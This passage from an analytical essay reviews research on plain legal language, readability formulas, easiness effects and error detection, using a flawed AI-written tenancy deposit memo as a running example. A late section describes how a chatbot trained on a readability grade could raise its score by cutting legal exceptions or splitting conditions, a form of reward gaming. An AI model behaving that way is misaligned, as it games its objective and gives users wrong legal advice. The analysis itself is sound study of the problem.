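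The comprehension test couldn't detect this. One of its statements was that a preponderance of the evidence means the greater weight of the evidence and nothing more. Anyone who heard the plain version should mark it true, but a careful listener to the old version could reasonably mark it false, reasoning that the jury must also believe the claim. If the correct answer on the key is "true", that listener loses a point despite having understood the old instruction.

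People often leave legal language alone because they fear that rewriting it will change its meaning, but California's experience suggests that this fear is exaggerated. Bruce Greenlee, an official responsible for the state's civil instructions, told Randall that appeal courts had reversed fewer than five cases over the plain versions in ten years, all because of the underlying law rather than the plain wording. This is good evidence that careful lawyers and judges can simplify legal text without causing many successful appeals. It is weaker evidence that no meaning changed, since a court corrects a mistake only after somebody notices it and appeals.

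An AI-written memo usually gets no such scrutiny, and a comprehension test can't replace it. Readers who understood the deposit memo will say that the time to sue ran out on 30 June 2026. They would get full marks on any test whose answer key came from the memo, even though the claim had expired in 2024. Jury researchers avoid this problem by starting from an official statement of the law, but a tenant who asks a chatbot about the time limit doesn't have one.

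### Contracts and interrupted sentences

Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson have tried to separate the features that make legal text hard. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, compared contracts with nine other kinds of written and spoken English, in a collection of about 10 million words. Contracts had far more rare jargon, passive verbs, unusual capitals and center-embedded clauses, which interrupt a sentence to insert another thought. Here is an invented example:

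> A landlord who holds a deposit must repay it within 30 days. A deposit includes any sum that a tenant pays as security, other than rent paid in advance.

A plain version finishes the first thought before starting the second:

> A landlord who holds a deposit must repay it within 30 days. "Deposit" includes any sum that a tenant pays as security, other than rent paid in advance.

In two experiments with 184 people, readers recalled and understood less of the excerpts that contained the difficult features, and center-embedding hurt recall more than the other features did. Even experienced readers were affected. The researchers estimated experience by asking people to pick out the authors from lists of names, as ACSH's *Understanding Lawyers* explains. *What did I sign?*, an earlier experiment on contracts, also found that center-embedding hurt recall more than passive verbs did, which is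 a reason to doubt Randall's emphasis on the passive.

Readability formulas ignore word order, so they can't detect center-embedding. Randall's example, "The jurors after considering all of the evidence must agree on a decision", is easier to read with "after considering all of the evidence" at the front, but it gets the same grade. Splitting an interrupted sentence in two does improve the score, as in the deposit example, but splitting a clear sentence of the same length improves it just as much.

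In a follow-up, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2023) asked whether legal training removes the difficulty. They tested 105 US lawyers on contract excerpts in "legalese" and in simpler wording with the same meaning. According to MIT News, the lawyers recalled about 45% of the legalese and over 50% of the simpler text. In the 2022 experiments, non-lawyers had recalled about 38% of the legalese and 45% to 50% of the simpler version. Non-lawyers therefore recalled at least as much of the simpler version as lawyers did of the legalese.

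These gains are useful, but people without legal training still forgot at least half of a short contract excerpt written in plain English. However, recall is a harder test than readers face when they have the document in front of them.

More than 100 other lawyers rated the simpler contracts as better written than the legalese versions, just as enforceable and more likely to be signed by a client. They were also more willing to hire whoever wrote the simpler ones. The researchers concluded that lawyers write legalese out of habit and convenience, mostly by copying old contracts, and not because they like it.

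Ken Adams, who wrote a style manual for contracts, criticized the design in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*. Adams had already dismissed the 2022 study in the post *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don't Already Know*, but considered this one worse because it was misleading. One complaint is that the legalese was a caricature. The sample excerpt contains "scienter", which Adams found in only 13 contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". The "simple" version was still ordinary legalese, with words such as "willfully" that Adams would never use.

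Of these two flaws, unusually bad originals would make simplification look more helpful to comprehension than it is with normal contracts, while half-hearted rewrites would make it look less helpful. Adams based this criticism on a single pair of excerpts, so it is hard to estimate the size of either effect.

The objection to the enforceability ratings is stronger. Adams argues that if both versions mean the same thing and the original has no enforceability problem, the simple one can't have one either, so asking lawyers about it is like asking whether the earth is flat. That is a little harsh, since a lawyer might wrongly believe that courts favor traditional wording, and it is useful to learn that most lawyers don't seem to believe this. But their ratings are opinions, and no court ruled on any of the contracts.

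Adams also points out that the sample avoids phrases that lawyers fight over, such as "time of the essence" and "indemnify and hold harmless". The researchers could hardly have included them, because a plain version would arguably have meant something different. So the experiment covers only cases where simplification is safe, while a chatbot rewriting a whole contract also has to handle those where a simpler text might change someone's rights without anyone noticing.

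Adams sent Martínez a draft of the criticism. Martínez replied that much of it looked "pretty reasonable" but that he had some comments. Two weeks later he and his co-authors decided not to offer any.

### Simpler disclosures that didn't help

Unlike jurors and paid volunteers, who have to attend to the text, consumers can scroll past it. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested recommended ways of simplifying privacy notices, along with warning boxes that highlight the terms people least expect. They concluded that none of these techniques "help inform respondents or affect their behavior" (quoted by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine).

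Omri Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book on the failure of mandatory disclosure, so the two researchers worried that readers would distrust a result that matched their expectations. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* reports that they took the unusual step of circulating a draft of the paper before collecting any data. This made it harder to adjust the analysis afterwards to get the answer they wanted. In testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) concluded broadly that simplification has been "tried for decades and failed".

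That is too sweeping for legal text in general, given the Massachusetts results, and for consumer terms too. *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports six online experiments that the Behavioural Insights Team ran for the British government in 2018, paying participants a little extra for each correct answer. In the first, 1,812 people saw the checkout page of a shop selling a T-shirt. When they had to click a link to read the terms, they answered an average of 3.4 out of 8 questions correctly. Showing the full terms in a box on the page raised the score by 26%, and showing four key terms as questions and answers raised it by 36%, to about 4.6.

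The full terms kept their original wording. Much of the gain came from putting terms where people would see them, which no readability score can measure. Readers' scores rose by 81% on the key terms in the summary and did not fall on the others. Whoever chooses the key terms therefore has a good deal of influence. A summary at the start of the deposit memo would probably have said that a tenant has three years to sue, and more readers would have remembered that incorrect time limit.

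The team also tried adding three friendly-looking features to a social media company's privacy policy of about 1,900 words: icons, stories about how the policy would affect a user named Sam, and boxes where readers could opt in or out. None of them improved comprehension, and the icons reduced it by 7.7%. In another experiment, a summary whose headings expanded when clicked was no better than an ordinary paragraph, perhaps because people had to click seven times to see everything. Participants' confidence in their understanding was virtually unrelated to their scores in that experiment.

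A tenant whose deposit is at stake has more reason to read the terms than someone buying a T-shirt. But a reviewer with forty AI drafts to approve may behave much like the shopper, so the first problem is getting that reviewer to read the memo at all.

### From understanding a document to judging it

The experiments measured several different outcomes, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

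| Study | Readers | Outcome measured | Effect of simpler wording or presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randall, 2014 | 58 students | Comprehension | Questions that at least 90% got right rose from 30% to 52% |
| Randall, 2019 | 214 students and 389 online participants | Comprehension | Up 2.5 points for students; 12 (listening) or 5 (reading) for the others |
| Martínez and colleagues, 2022 | 184 people | Recall and comprehension | Both higher |
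| Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | 105 lawyers | Recall and comprehension | Recall rose from about 45% to over 50% |
| Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Over 100 other lawyers | Preference and perceived enforceability | Preferred; rated equally enforceable |
| Ben-Shahar and Chilton | Survey respondents | Knowledge and behavior | None |
| Behavioural Insights Team, first experiment | 1,812 online participants | Comprehension | Up 26% to 36% |
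| Bucher and colleagues | 300 online participants | Correct decisions | More correct decisions |

None of these studies measured success in court, the outcome many lawyers would care about most. *Lawyers Should Use Plain Language* recommends plain language for appeal briefs as well as jury instructions, because readers can't act on what they can't understand. Even if readable briefs win more often, the reason would be hard to establish. A strong case may be easier to state simply, and clients with more money may hire both better writers and better lawyers. Winning is also a poor measure of whether a judge could spot the errors in a brief, since a brief may win because it presents a bad precedent so smoothly that nobody looks it up.

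None of the jury or contract experiments tested whether readers could find a legal mistake. The closest is the experiment by Bucher and colleagues, in which each participant tried to tell good privacy policies from bad ones by accepting or rejecting 36 policies for hypothetical apps. Each policy listed things the company did or didn't do, such as using the phone's location. The screen showed five "red flag" practices above the policy, and a policy was bad if it contained more than two of them. Rejecting a policy left the participant with a 50% chance of winning an $8 prize. Accepting a good policy raised that chance by up to 50 percentage points, and accepting a bad one lowered it by up to the same amount.

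The researchers varied the wording, using either short separate lines or long legalistic paragraphs. They also varied the content, adding ten irrelevant practices to the five that mattered in half of the designs. People accepted more bad policies when the wording was long, but they did not reject more good ones. In signal detection terms, where rejecting a bad policy is a hit, short wording raised the hit rate without raising false alarms, so sensitivity improved. This is the best evidence here for the substitution argument, because plainer text made people better at judging policies, not just more trusting.

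Unlike the wordy style, the irrelevant practices led people to reject more good policies without catching more bad ones. They also did more damage, since people were less accurate with short lines and ten irrelevant practices than with legalistic paragraphs and none. Bucher and colleagues computed Reading Ease for every policy and found that it rose and fell with their own measure of comprehension overall. But the score depended only on the wording, so it did not reflect the greater harm from irrelevant practices. A model rewarded for its readability score could pad a memo with short, irrelevant sentences without lowering that score.

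When more of the prize depended on the decision, people rejected fewer good policies, but their rate of accepting bad ones changed much less. So a tenant with a large deposit at risk may read a memo more carefully and still accept a bad one.

The task was easier than checking a legal memo in that the participants knew which five practices to look for, and the policy stated truthfully whether the company engaged in each. To catch the deposit memo's most serious error, a tenant would need a similar list of the exceptions in the Tenancy Deposits Act, which someone who knows the Act would first have to write.

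## Ease of reading, confidence and the detection of errors

Premise 2 is that readers who understand a text better catch more of its errors. The experiment by Bucher and colleagues supports it, since plain wording helped people tell good privacy policies from bad ones. But those people had a list of five practices to look for. Someone reading an AI-written memo usually has to suspect a problem without such a list, and easy wording could make suspicion more or less likely.

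Plain wording may free attention for checking. A tenant still puzzling over what "falls due" means has less attention left to check the dates in the deposit memo.

Easy text may also feel true and familiar, so that readers check it less. This could impair error detection in two ways. If readers treat the feeling as evidence of truth, their response bias will change. Their threshold for flagging a passage will rise, so they will miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms. If they also read less carefully, their sensitivity will fall, because they will overlook the details that distinguish flawed passages from sound ones. A warning to be more suspicious might correct the bias, but it can't supply details that readers never noticed.

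### Attention and belief

Experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in the early 1990s suggest that rejecting a false statement takes attention. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes how participants read statements labelled as true or false. When they had too little attention to spare, they were more likely to remember false statements as true than true ones as false. Gilbert proposed that people accept a statement as they understand it and reject it only in a second step that takes more effort. If so, wording that is easier to understand should leave readers more attention for rejecting false statements.

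Other psychologists doubt this account. Nadarevic and Erdfelder argue that people who have forgotten a label guess "true", which would be a response bias rather than a difference in memory. Street and Kingstone found that the tendency to believe appeared only when people couldn't answer "unsure". In a law office, a reviewer who can only approve or reject passages may likewise approve some that they would otherwise have marked as doubtful.

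Fort and Shulman describe more direct evidence that ease of reading can help people detect errors. In an experiment on vaccine news, people who first saw an infographic identified false stories better than those who first read an ordinary news story or saw nothing. They were also more confident in their judgments than those who saw nothing. But an infographic can supply facts that expose a false story, so the improvement may have come from its content.

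### Why easy statements feel true

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, asked 229 undergraduates whether each of 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", was true. The statements were about both famous and obscure cities and appeared on a white screen, some in easily visible colors such as blue and red, and others in harder-to-see colors such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the harder-to-see statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easy ones significantly more often.

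The color of a sentence is unrelated to where Osorno is, so this is an effect on bias. The effect was also small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. A reader who knows the subject has much better evidence than the look of the page.

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people use ease as a sign of truth because they have learned that it usually is one. Antes and colleagues describe how Unkelbach first replicated the contrast effect and then trained people on statements in which easy-to-read print went with falsehood. After the training, people tended to take ease as a sign of falsehood instead.

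Judging a memo by its clarity seems fairly sensible when a person wrote it, because people who write clearly have often thought clearly too. A chatbot can write clearly whether or not it is right, so clarity is a much weaker clue to the quality of its memos. Readers could in principle unlearn the habit of trusting clear writing, but they would have to find out which memos were wrong. A tenant who relies on a memo, for example, may discover that it was wrong only when a court dismisses the claim.

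### Simplified arguments and the wish for an expert

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) reviews experiments on the effects of simpler wording. In the original study, people without medical training read short arguments for claims about medical causes, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgment more and had less desire to consult an expert. The researchers call this the easiness effect.

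Both versions dealt with the same complicated issue, so readers needed expertise to judge either one. The claims were fictitious, so prior knowledge of them couldn't affect the results. Later experiments found the same pattern with real magazine articles. It persisted, though sometimes more weakly, when readers learned that a claim was controversial, that the topic was complex or that the source wasn't credible.

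Losing interest in expert advice could be the most harmful part of the effect for the tenant. A tenant who finds the deposit memo easy to read and feels able to judge it alone loses the best chance of learning that it omits the one-year time limit.

Scharrer and colleagues (2021) tested whether the effect still occurs when readers already have an opinion. They chose 43 German students who firmly believed that people are the main cause of climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two attributed climate change to human activities, such as methane emissions, and two to natural causes, such as changes in solar activity. In each pair, one text was full of technical terms and the other was easy to understand. The table shows the average ratings after reading, on a scale from 1 to 7.

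| Rating | Matches belief, easy | Matches belief, difficult | Contradicts belief, easy | Contradicts belief, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Trust in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Desire to consult an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Easy wording had a significant effect on all four ratings when the claim matched the students' beliefs, but on none when it contradicted them. (Two sentences in the paper's results reverse the effect on consulting an expert, but the averages and the discussion agree on its direction.) Averaged over both kinds of claim, the effects were large. After setting aside other sources of variation, the analysis attributed about 31% of the remaining variation in credibility and about 15% in agreement to ease. These figures are imprecise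 because the study had only 43 students, and for agreement the difference between the two kinds of claim narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066).

The gap between students' agreement with human causes and with natural causes was 2.47 points with easy texts and 1.84 with difficult ones, so easy wording seems to have helped them separate true claims from false ones. But every student started with the correct belief, so these results don't show that easy wording improves judgment. It may mainly strengthen agreement with what people already think, which would help readers whose beliefs are right and harm those whose beliefs are wrong, such as a tenant who assumes that three years is the usual time limit.

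The students also had to explain their judgments in a letter to an imaginary friend. More than a third mentioned how hard the text was after reading a difficult one, but at most 14% mentioned how easy it was after reading an easy one. So asking reviewers why they trusted a memo may not reveal that its plain wording influenced them.

Policy arguments may work differently. Scharrer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read policies in simple or complex language. Simple language raised their ratings of policies that fitted their politics and lowered their ratings of policies that didn't. Perhaps the ease of reading made people more confident in whichever judgment they had reached. Or perhaps they could see more clearly what each policy proposed, which is what reformers want plain wording to achieve.

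### The easiness effect in video summaries

The most recent of these studies, *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025), used animated videos instead of text. The 179 participants were university students who weren't studying psychology. Each watched four videos of about two minutes that summarized psychology papers using either the original abstracts or plain-language summaries.

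Students who got the plain summaries rated the studies as more credible (5.16 out of 7, compared with 4.56) and were more confident that they could evaluate them (3.52 compared with 3.11). These effects were smaller than those in the climate experiment. Ease accounted for about 7% of the variation in credibility and 3% in confidence. The students did not feel significantly more able to make a decision without further information (3.14 compared with 2.92), and they were just as interested in reading the full paper or watching another video.

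This last result weakens the case that plain text discourages checking. In an earlier study of written summaries, which Salzmann and colleagues also describe, readers of plain summaries felt more able to decide without an expert but were also more interested in seeing the full article. People may look things up because they are confused or because they have understood enough to become curious. All these answers are about intentions, which may differ from what people would do with a real memo.

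About half the students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the easiness effect and how to counteract it. It changed none of their ratings. Videos that have reduced other biases were mostly around half an hour long, so this one may have been too short. In another experiment, Scharrer and colleagues had more success with labels warning that fact-checkers disputed a text. The labels lowered agreement and increased the desire to consult an expert, though easy texts remained more persuasive than difficult ones. Such a warning could be an easy way for a law office to make readers suspicious more readily.

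Readers may also trust difficult text. Salzmann and colleagues cite several studies in which references, details of methods and other scientific features made a text more credible. In one of them, which compared these features with easy wording, only the scientific features affected credibility. Legal memos have similar features, such as section numbers and case names. A tenant might therefore trust a memo in dense legalese as much as a plain one, so making AI-written memos harder to read would be a poor way to reduce misplaced trust.

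None of these experiments measured whether participants detected errors. In the video experiment, for example, the researchers planted no mistakes, so giving a higher credibility rating was not an error.

### The Moses illusion and hard-to-read fonts

The question about how many animals Moses took on the ark is closer to a test of error detection, because it contains a planted error. Psychologists call people's failure to notice it the Moses illusion. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested whether people would notice the error more often if the question was harder to read. They gave 32 students two questions, either in black Arial or in gray Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. They warned the students that some questions might have no correct answer and told them to write "can't say" for those.

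The other question was sound: which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives?

| Font | "Two" (Moses) | "Can't say" (Moses) | "Switzerland" (clocks) | "Can't say" (clocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 6% | 88% | 0% |
| Hard | 53% | 40% | 53% | 0% |

Students did better on the flawed question when the font was hard to read, but worse on the sound one. Across both questions, they answered correctly 47% of the time in either font. Song and Schwarz concluded that reading difficulty makes people less willing to rely on the first answer that comes to mind, which helps only when that answer is wrong.

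Whether this is a change in sensitivity depends on what counts as suspicion. If any answer except the obvious one counts, 12% of students were suspicious of each question in the easy font and 47% in the hard font. Sensitivity was then zero in both fonts, and the hard font changed only the bias. If only "can't say" counts, the hard font increased correct detections without causing any false alarms, so sensitivity improved. The experiment had only one question of each kind, which is too few to establish whether sensitivity changed.

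In a second experiment, 60 students were asked what Joshua was swallowed by in the Bible (Jonah was the one swallowed). The hard font reduced answers such as "whale" from 47% to 23%. Correct answers to the Swiss question also fell, from 63% to 50%, but this difference was not significant.

Attempts to replicate the font effect have had mixed results. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston. In the normal font 69% answered "two", and in the hard font 66% did, which is not a significant difference. But they had not warned people about flawed questions. Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, included the warning in an online class project with 52 people. In the easy font 92% answered "two", and in the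 hard font 69% did, a difference they reported as significant (p = 0.04). An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p ≈ 0.075. They reported no result for the Swiss question, so their experiment can't show whether the hard font made people more discerning or just more hesitant.

A hard-to-read font might still prompt people who already expect errors to look for them. But the broader theory, that hard-to-read print makes people think more carefully, has held up poorly. It rests largely on a 2007 experiment in which 40 Princeton students solved three problems with tempting wrong answers. One problem asked how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Students solved an average of 1.90 problems in a normal font and 2.45 in a hard-to-read one.

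Meyer and colleagues pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. The average scores for the two fonts were nearly identical, at 1.43 and 1.42. The original difference came mainly from one problem, which only 20% of the normal-font group solved, compared with 50% of a larger sample of Princeton students. So the hard-to-read font probably looked helpful because the comparison group did unusually badly by chance. In the experiments that recorded time, the hard-to-read font slowed people slightly, from 50 seconds to 53, without making them more accurate.

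The same 2007 paper had reported a benefit for judging whether conclusions follow logically from premises, which is closer to what a lawyer does. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a large international project found no such benefit, with an effect of −0.03 standard deviations compared with 0.64 in the original. *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) examined the framing effect, which is people's tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. A hard font had no reliable effect on 158 people in the laboratory but reduced the bias in a larger sample.

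*Demotivated, but still attentive* (2025), which tested a 2,780-word scientific article in three fonts, also found that hard-to-read fonts reduced readers' motivation, though they didn't affect comprehension or how often people's minds wandered. The loss of motivation matters for reviewers who have many drafts to approve.

### Planted errors and contradictions

Estimating sensitivity takes more than two questions. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, ran four experiments with 914 people in total. In the first, 98 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. The instructions warned about such questions, and every question included "can't say" as an option.

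On the 20 flawed questions, students correctly chose "can't say" 7.88 times on average and fell for the error 9.74 times. On the 20 sound questions, they wrongly chose "can't say" 2.12 times. These averages give a hit rate of 39% and a false alarm rate of 11%, so *d′* is about 0.98 and *c* is about 0.76. The students could tell flawed questions from sound ones to some extent, but they were strongly biased towards accepting questions. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have caught about 69% of the flawed questions and wrongly rejected about 31% of the sound ones.

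Readers missed some of the errors because they didn't know the correct facts. When 120 students from the same population answered direct questions about the key facts, such as who took the animals on the ark, they were right only 69.7% of the time.

Lack of effort seems to explain less. In the last two experiments, people could win or lose money depending on their answers, and this reduced the illusion only slightly. Bucher and colleagues also found that a larger stake did little to stop people from accepting bad privacy policies. A lawyer's fear of sanctions may be a stronger motive than a small bonus, but it is unlikely to be enough by itself.

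The kind of error matters more. Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated the illusion in 1981, found that people missed 52% of the errors in the original questions. Nobody missed the error when the question said Nixon took the animals on the ark, because Nixon has nothing to do with the Bible. Readers overlook the error with Moses because he resembles Noah in many ways. The false quotation in the deposit memo is a similarly plausible substitution, since a tenant might expect a time limit to start either when the deposit falls due or when the tenancy ends.

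Erickson and Mattson also tested statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark". People missed only 26.5% of these errors. They were now judging statements as true or false instead of answering questions, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, putting the doubtful element where readers will focus on it looks more promising than shortening the sentence, and readability formulas don't measure that placement.

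All these errors conflict with what readers already know, whereas the memo's date error conflicts with another part of the memo. In *The Illusion of Knowing* (1982), Arthur Glenberg, Alex Wilkinson and William Epstein studied this second kind of error by planting contradictions in short passages. College students often missed the contradictions even though they knew to look for them, and many who missed one still rated their understanding as high. This doesn't refute premise 2, because those students had understood less than they thought. But it does mean that readers saying they understood a memo is poor evidence that they checked it.

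### Does feeling at ease improve detection?

Fort and Shulman's experiment is much larger than most of these, and its conclusion appears to support plain writing. It linked the feeling that a text was easy to read with greater confidence, and greater confidence with better detection of misinformation.

The 1,019 online participants began with a task designed to feel easy or difficult. Some read an article about regulating technology companies, with a Flesch-Kincaid grade of either 8.8 or 15.1. The others had to name either two or eight leaders of technology companies. Everyone then judged the same 20 statements, 12 of them false, on topics including electric cars, celebrities and the death of Princess Diana.

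The ease therefore came from the task before the test, not from the statements themselves. This is like giving a lawyer an easy email to read and then measuring how well they check an unrelated memo. Such a test can show whether a feeling of ease carries over to the next task, but not whether writing a memo plainly makes its errors easier to find.

The feeling of ease had almost no overall effect on sensitivity. Average *d′* was 0.98 after an easy task and 0.99 after a difficult one, and the true difference probably lies between about −0.11 and 0.09. Fort and Shulman estimated the direct effect of an easy task, excluding its effects through felt ease and confidence, at −0.03, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

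The positive finding comes from a mediation analysis, which tries to separate the ways a cause might produce its effect. People given the easy task reported more ease. Those who reported more ease also expressed more confidence in their understanding of current events, and those with more confidence had a slightly higher *d′*. Multiplying the strengths of these links gives an indirect effect on *d′* of 0.01 for the article and 0.02 for the list of names. For an unbiased reader with a *d′* of 1, a gain of 0.02 would raise the share of correct judgments from 69.1% to about 69.5%.

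Even this small effect may not be real. Fort and Shulman randomly assigned the tasks but could not randomly assign confidence. People who know more about current events may find tasks easier, feel more confident and recognize more false claims, without any of these causing the others. Fort and Shulman also measured confidence after the detection test, because asking earlier might have made people try harder. Doing well on the test could therefore have raised confidence, and they advise skepticism until the order of cause and effect is known.

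The raw averages also fit the theory poorly. Confidence was slightly lower after the easy tasks, at 4.73 compared with 4.89. It was highest among people who had to name eight technology leaders, perhaps because the effort reminded them how much they knew. In the statistical model, the easy tasks have a positive effect on confidence through felt ease, but a separate negative effect offsets it.

More confident people were also more inclined to answer "true", so the small gain in sensitivity through confidence came with an equally small shift toward acceptance. The overall effects on bias were inconsistent. People who read the easy article were a little less inclined to answer "true" than those who read the difficult one, while the list of names had the opposite effect. Fort and Shulman also found a strong correlation between their measures of sensitivity and bias (−0.61), which suggests that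 the data don't fit the assumptions needed to separate the two.

So the experiment gives little support to either side. A feeling of ease did not make people noticeably more gullible or sharper about the next thing they read.

### What this means for a lawyer checking a memo

Error detection depends on what the reader has understood, not only on how easy the text feels. Researchers have often assumed that all sources of ease work alike, which may be roughly true of the feeling but need not be true of understanding. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) note in *Metacognitive experiences as information* that contrast, fonts and handwriting affect the basic process of identifying what is on the page. A hard-to-read font slows that process without changing what the words mean. A developer who rewards a chatbot for readability changes its wording, not the font, so the failed font experiments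 are weak evidence for or against plain wording.

Simpler vocabulary can help a tenant understand a memo but remove a clue that a lawyer would use. Lawyers call a signed agreement to suspend a deadline a "tolling agreement". If the deposit memo had used that term in describing *Hale v. Orme*, a lawyer would have asked whether this landlord and tenant had signed one. The plain statement that "the clock stops while landlord and tenant negotiate" doesn't prompt that question. The experiments on the easiness effect made similar changes to vocabulary, but they measured trust, so they can't show how often such clues disappear or how much the gain in understanding makes up for their loss.

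There is better evidence that sentence structure and layout affect error detection. Of the cases here, only in Bucher and colleagues' test of privacy policies did plainer wording in the judged text itself clearly improve sensitivity. The difficult version combined legalistic wording with long paragraphs, so the improvement may have come from changing either. Martínez and colleagues found that lawyers, too, remember less of a contract when it is written in legalese. Someone who has forgotten one clause can't notice that another contradicts it, so simpler sentences would probably help a lawyer find contradictions in a memo, though perhaps not by much if the lawyer can reread it.

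If a reader lacks background knowledge, rewording a sentence may not help at all. Lawyers differ most from the people in these experiments in what they already know, and Speckmann and Unkelbach note that expertise reduces the Moses illusion. But a housing lawyer reading a memo on tax law may do little better than the students.

None of the detection experiments tested lawyers on legal arguments. Kirchner and colleagues had people check AI-written solutions under time pressure, but the problems were in school mathematics. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for errors that a lawyer can find by reading the text alone. One good experiment supports it, but there is no estimate of how large the effect is in legal work. The evidence that easy-to-read text increases trust is stronger, though it too comes mostly from students and members of the public.

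A lawyer who doesn't already know *Hale v. Orme* can't tell whether the memo's plausible description of it is true without looking up the case. Plain wording can do little to help with this, but it can affect whether they look. Readers of simplified medical arguments trusted their own judgment more and wanted less help. If lawyers react to a plain memo in the same way, they will be less likely to look up the case.

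## What happens when readability becomes the training target

Premise 3 is that the links between readability scores, comprehension and error detection survive when developers train a model to raise the score. In ordinary writing, those links may depend on people who write short sentences also being careful about everything else. A model trained on the score is rewarded only for the features the score counts, and training favors the easiest ways to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

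### Improving the grade of the deposit memo

Suppose that the chatbot had first stated the tenant's time limit correctly and then revised the passage to get a better Flesch-Kincaid grade.

| Version | Text | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correct draft | A tenant may sue within three years of the end of the tenancy, unless the landlord has sent a list of deductions, in which case the tenant must sue within one year of the list. | 13.2 |
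| Split in two | A tenant may sue within three years of the end of the tenancy. But if the landlord has sent a list of deductions, the tenant must sue within one year of the list. | 5.9 |
| Exception cut | A tenant may sue within three years of the end of the tenancy. | 4.9 |
| Exception cut, rest split | A tenant may sue. The limit is three years. It runs from the end of the tenancy. | 1.2 |

Splitting the sentence in two improves the draft. But the last version, which omits the exception, gets the best grade and gives the worst advice. A tenant who read it in early 2024 would think they had about two years left to bring the claim, when it was due to expire on 14 April. Cutting the exception lowers the grade by only one, much less than splitting the sentence does, so the formula gives only a weak incentive to cut it, but no incentive to keep it.

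Splitting a sentence can also do harm without removing any facts. An accurate account of *Hale v. Orme* might read, "If both sides have signed an agreement to suspend the deadline, the clock stops during talks," which is at grade 6.1. Splitting it into "Both sides can sign an agreement to suspend the deadline. The clock stops during talks" lowers the grade to 3.1. But the split version no longer makes stopping the clock conditional on a signed agreement, and its last sentence is the false rule from the original memo.

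### Random full stops

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, showed that simple mechanical edits can improve a grade. They edited the output of five programs that simplify sentences. Inserting a full stop at a random place in every sentence lowered one program's grade from 5.0 to 1.4, and doing this to one sentence in ten was enough to give that program the best grade of the five. When they also replaced the longest word in every sentence with "the", the grade fell to 0.2. That replacement would turn "a list of deductions" in the correct draft above into "a list of the".

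Researchers usually report such grades next to BLEU and SARI, which compare a program's output with a simplification written by a person. These measures gave little protection against this manipulation. Adding a random full stop to every sentence lowered BLEU from 0.237 to 0.195 and SARI only from 0.363 to 0.361. Tanprasert and Kauchak didn't test readers, but random full stops clearly don't help them.

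A current chatbot trained on a readability grade probably wouldn't put full stops in the wrong places, since developers also reward grammatical text. Changes that still read well, such as dropping a condition, would raise its reward more.

### What language models leave out

Governments already use AI to simplify the law. Hariri and Ho (2025) report in *AI for Statutory Simplification* that one US state has claimed to eliminate a third of its code this way. They tested language models on questions about state labor law and found them useful for preliminary research, but far less accurate than their promoters promised.

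The best evidence on what gets lost comes from studies in which researchers asked models to simplify or summarize texts. Training on a readability score is different from a request because it would push models toward a higher score repeatedly, with no other goal. Still, these studies show what models tend to lose even without being rewarded for it.

In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, Le (2026) asked four older models to explain 60 complex articles of Vietnamese law to a layperson, with a practical example. Each model explained every article twice, for 480 explanations in total. Five law students rated the accuracy of the explanations and listed the errors in them, and 253 people without legal expertise rated their readability.

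| Model | Readability (out of 5) | Accuracy (out of 5) | Omitted exceptions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 4.93 | 4.39 | 21 | 89 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.78 | 4.71 | 19 | 196 |
| GPT-4o | 4.55 | 3.78 | 22 | 168 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.41 | 4.65 | 23 | 141 |

The students found 85 omitted exceptions or limitations, about one for every six explanations. Le describes a trade-off between readability and accuracy, but the table gives this little support, since the most readable model also made the fewest errors. A trade-off would also be hard to establish with only four models. The number of omissions was almost the same for every model, so a tenant choosing the most readable one would have gained no protection against the error that matters most in the deposit memo.

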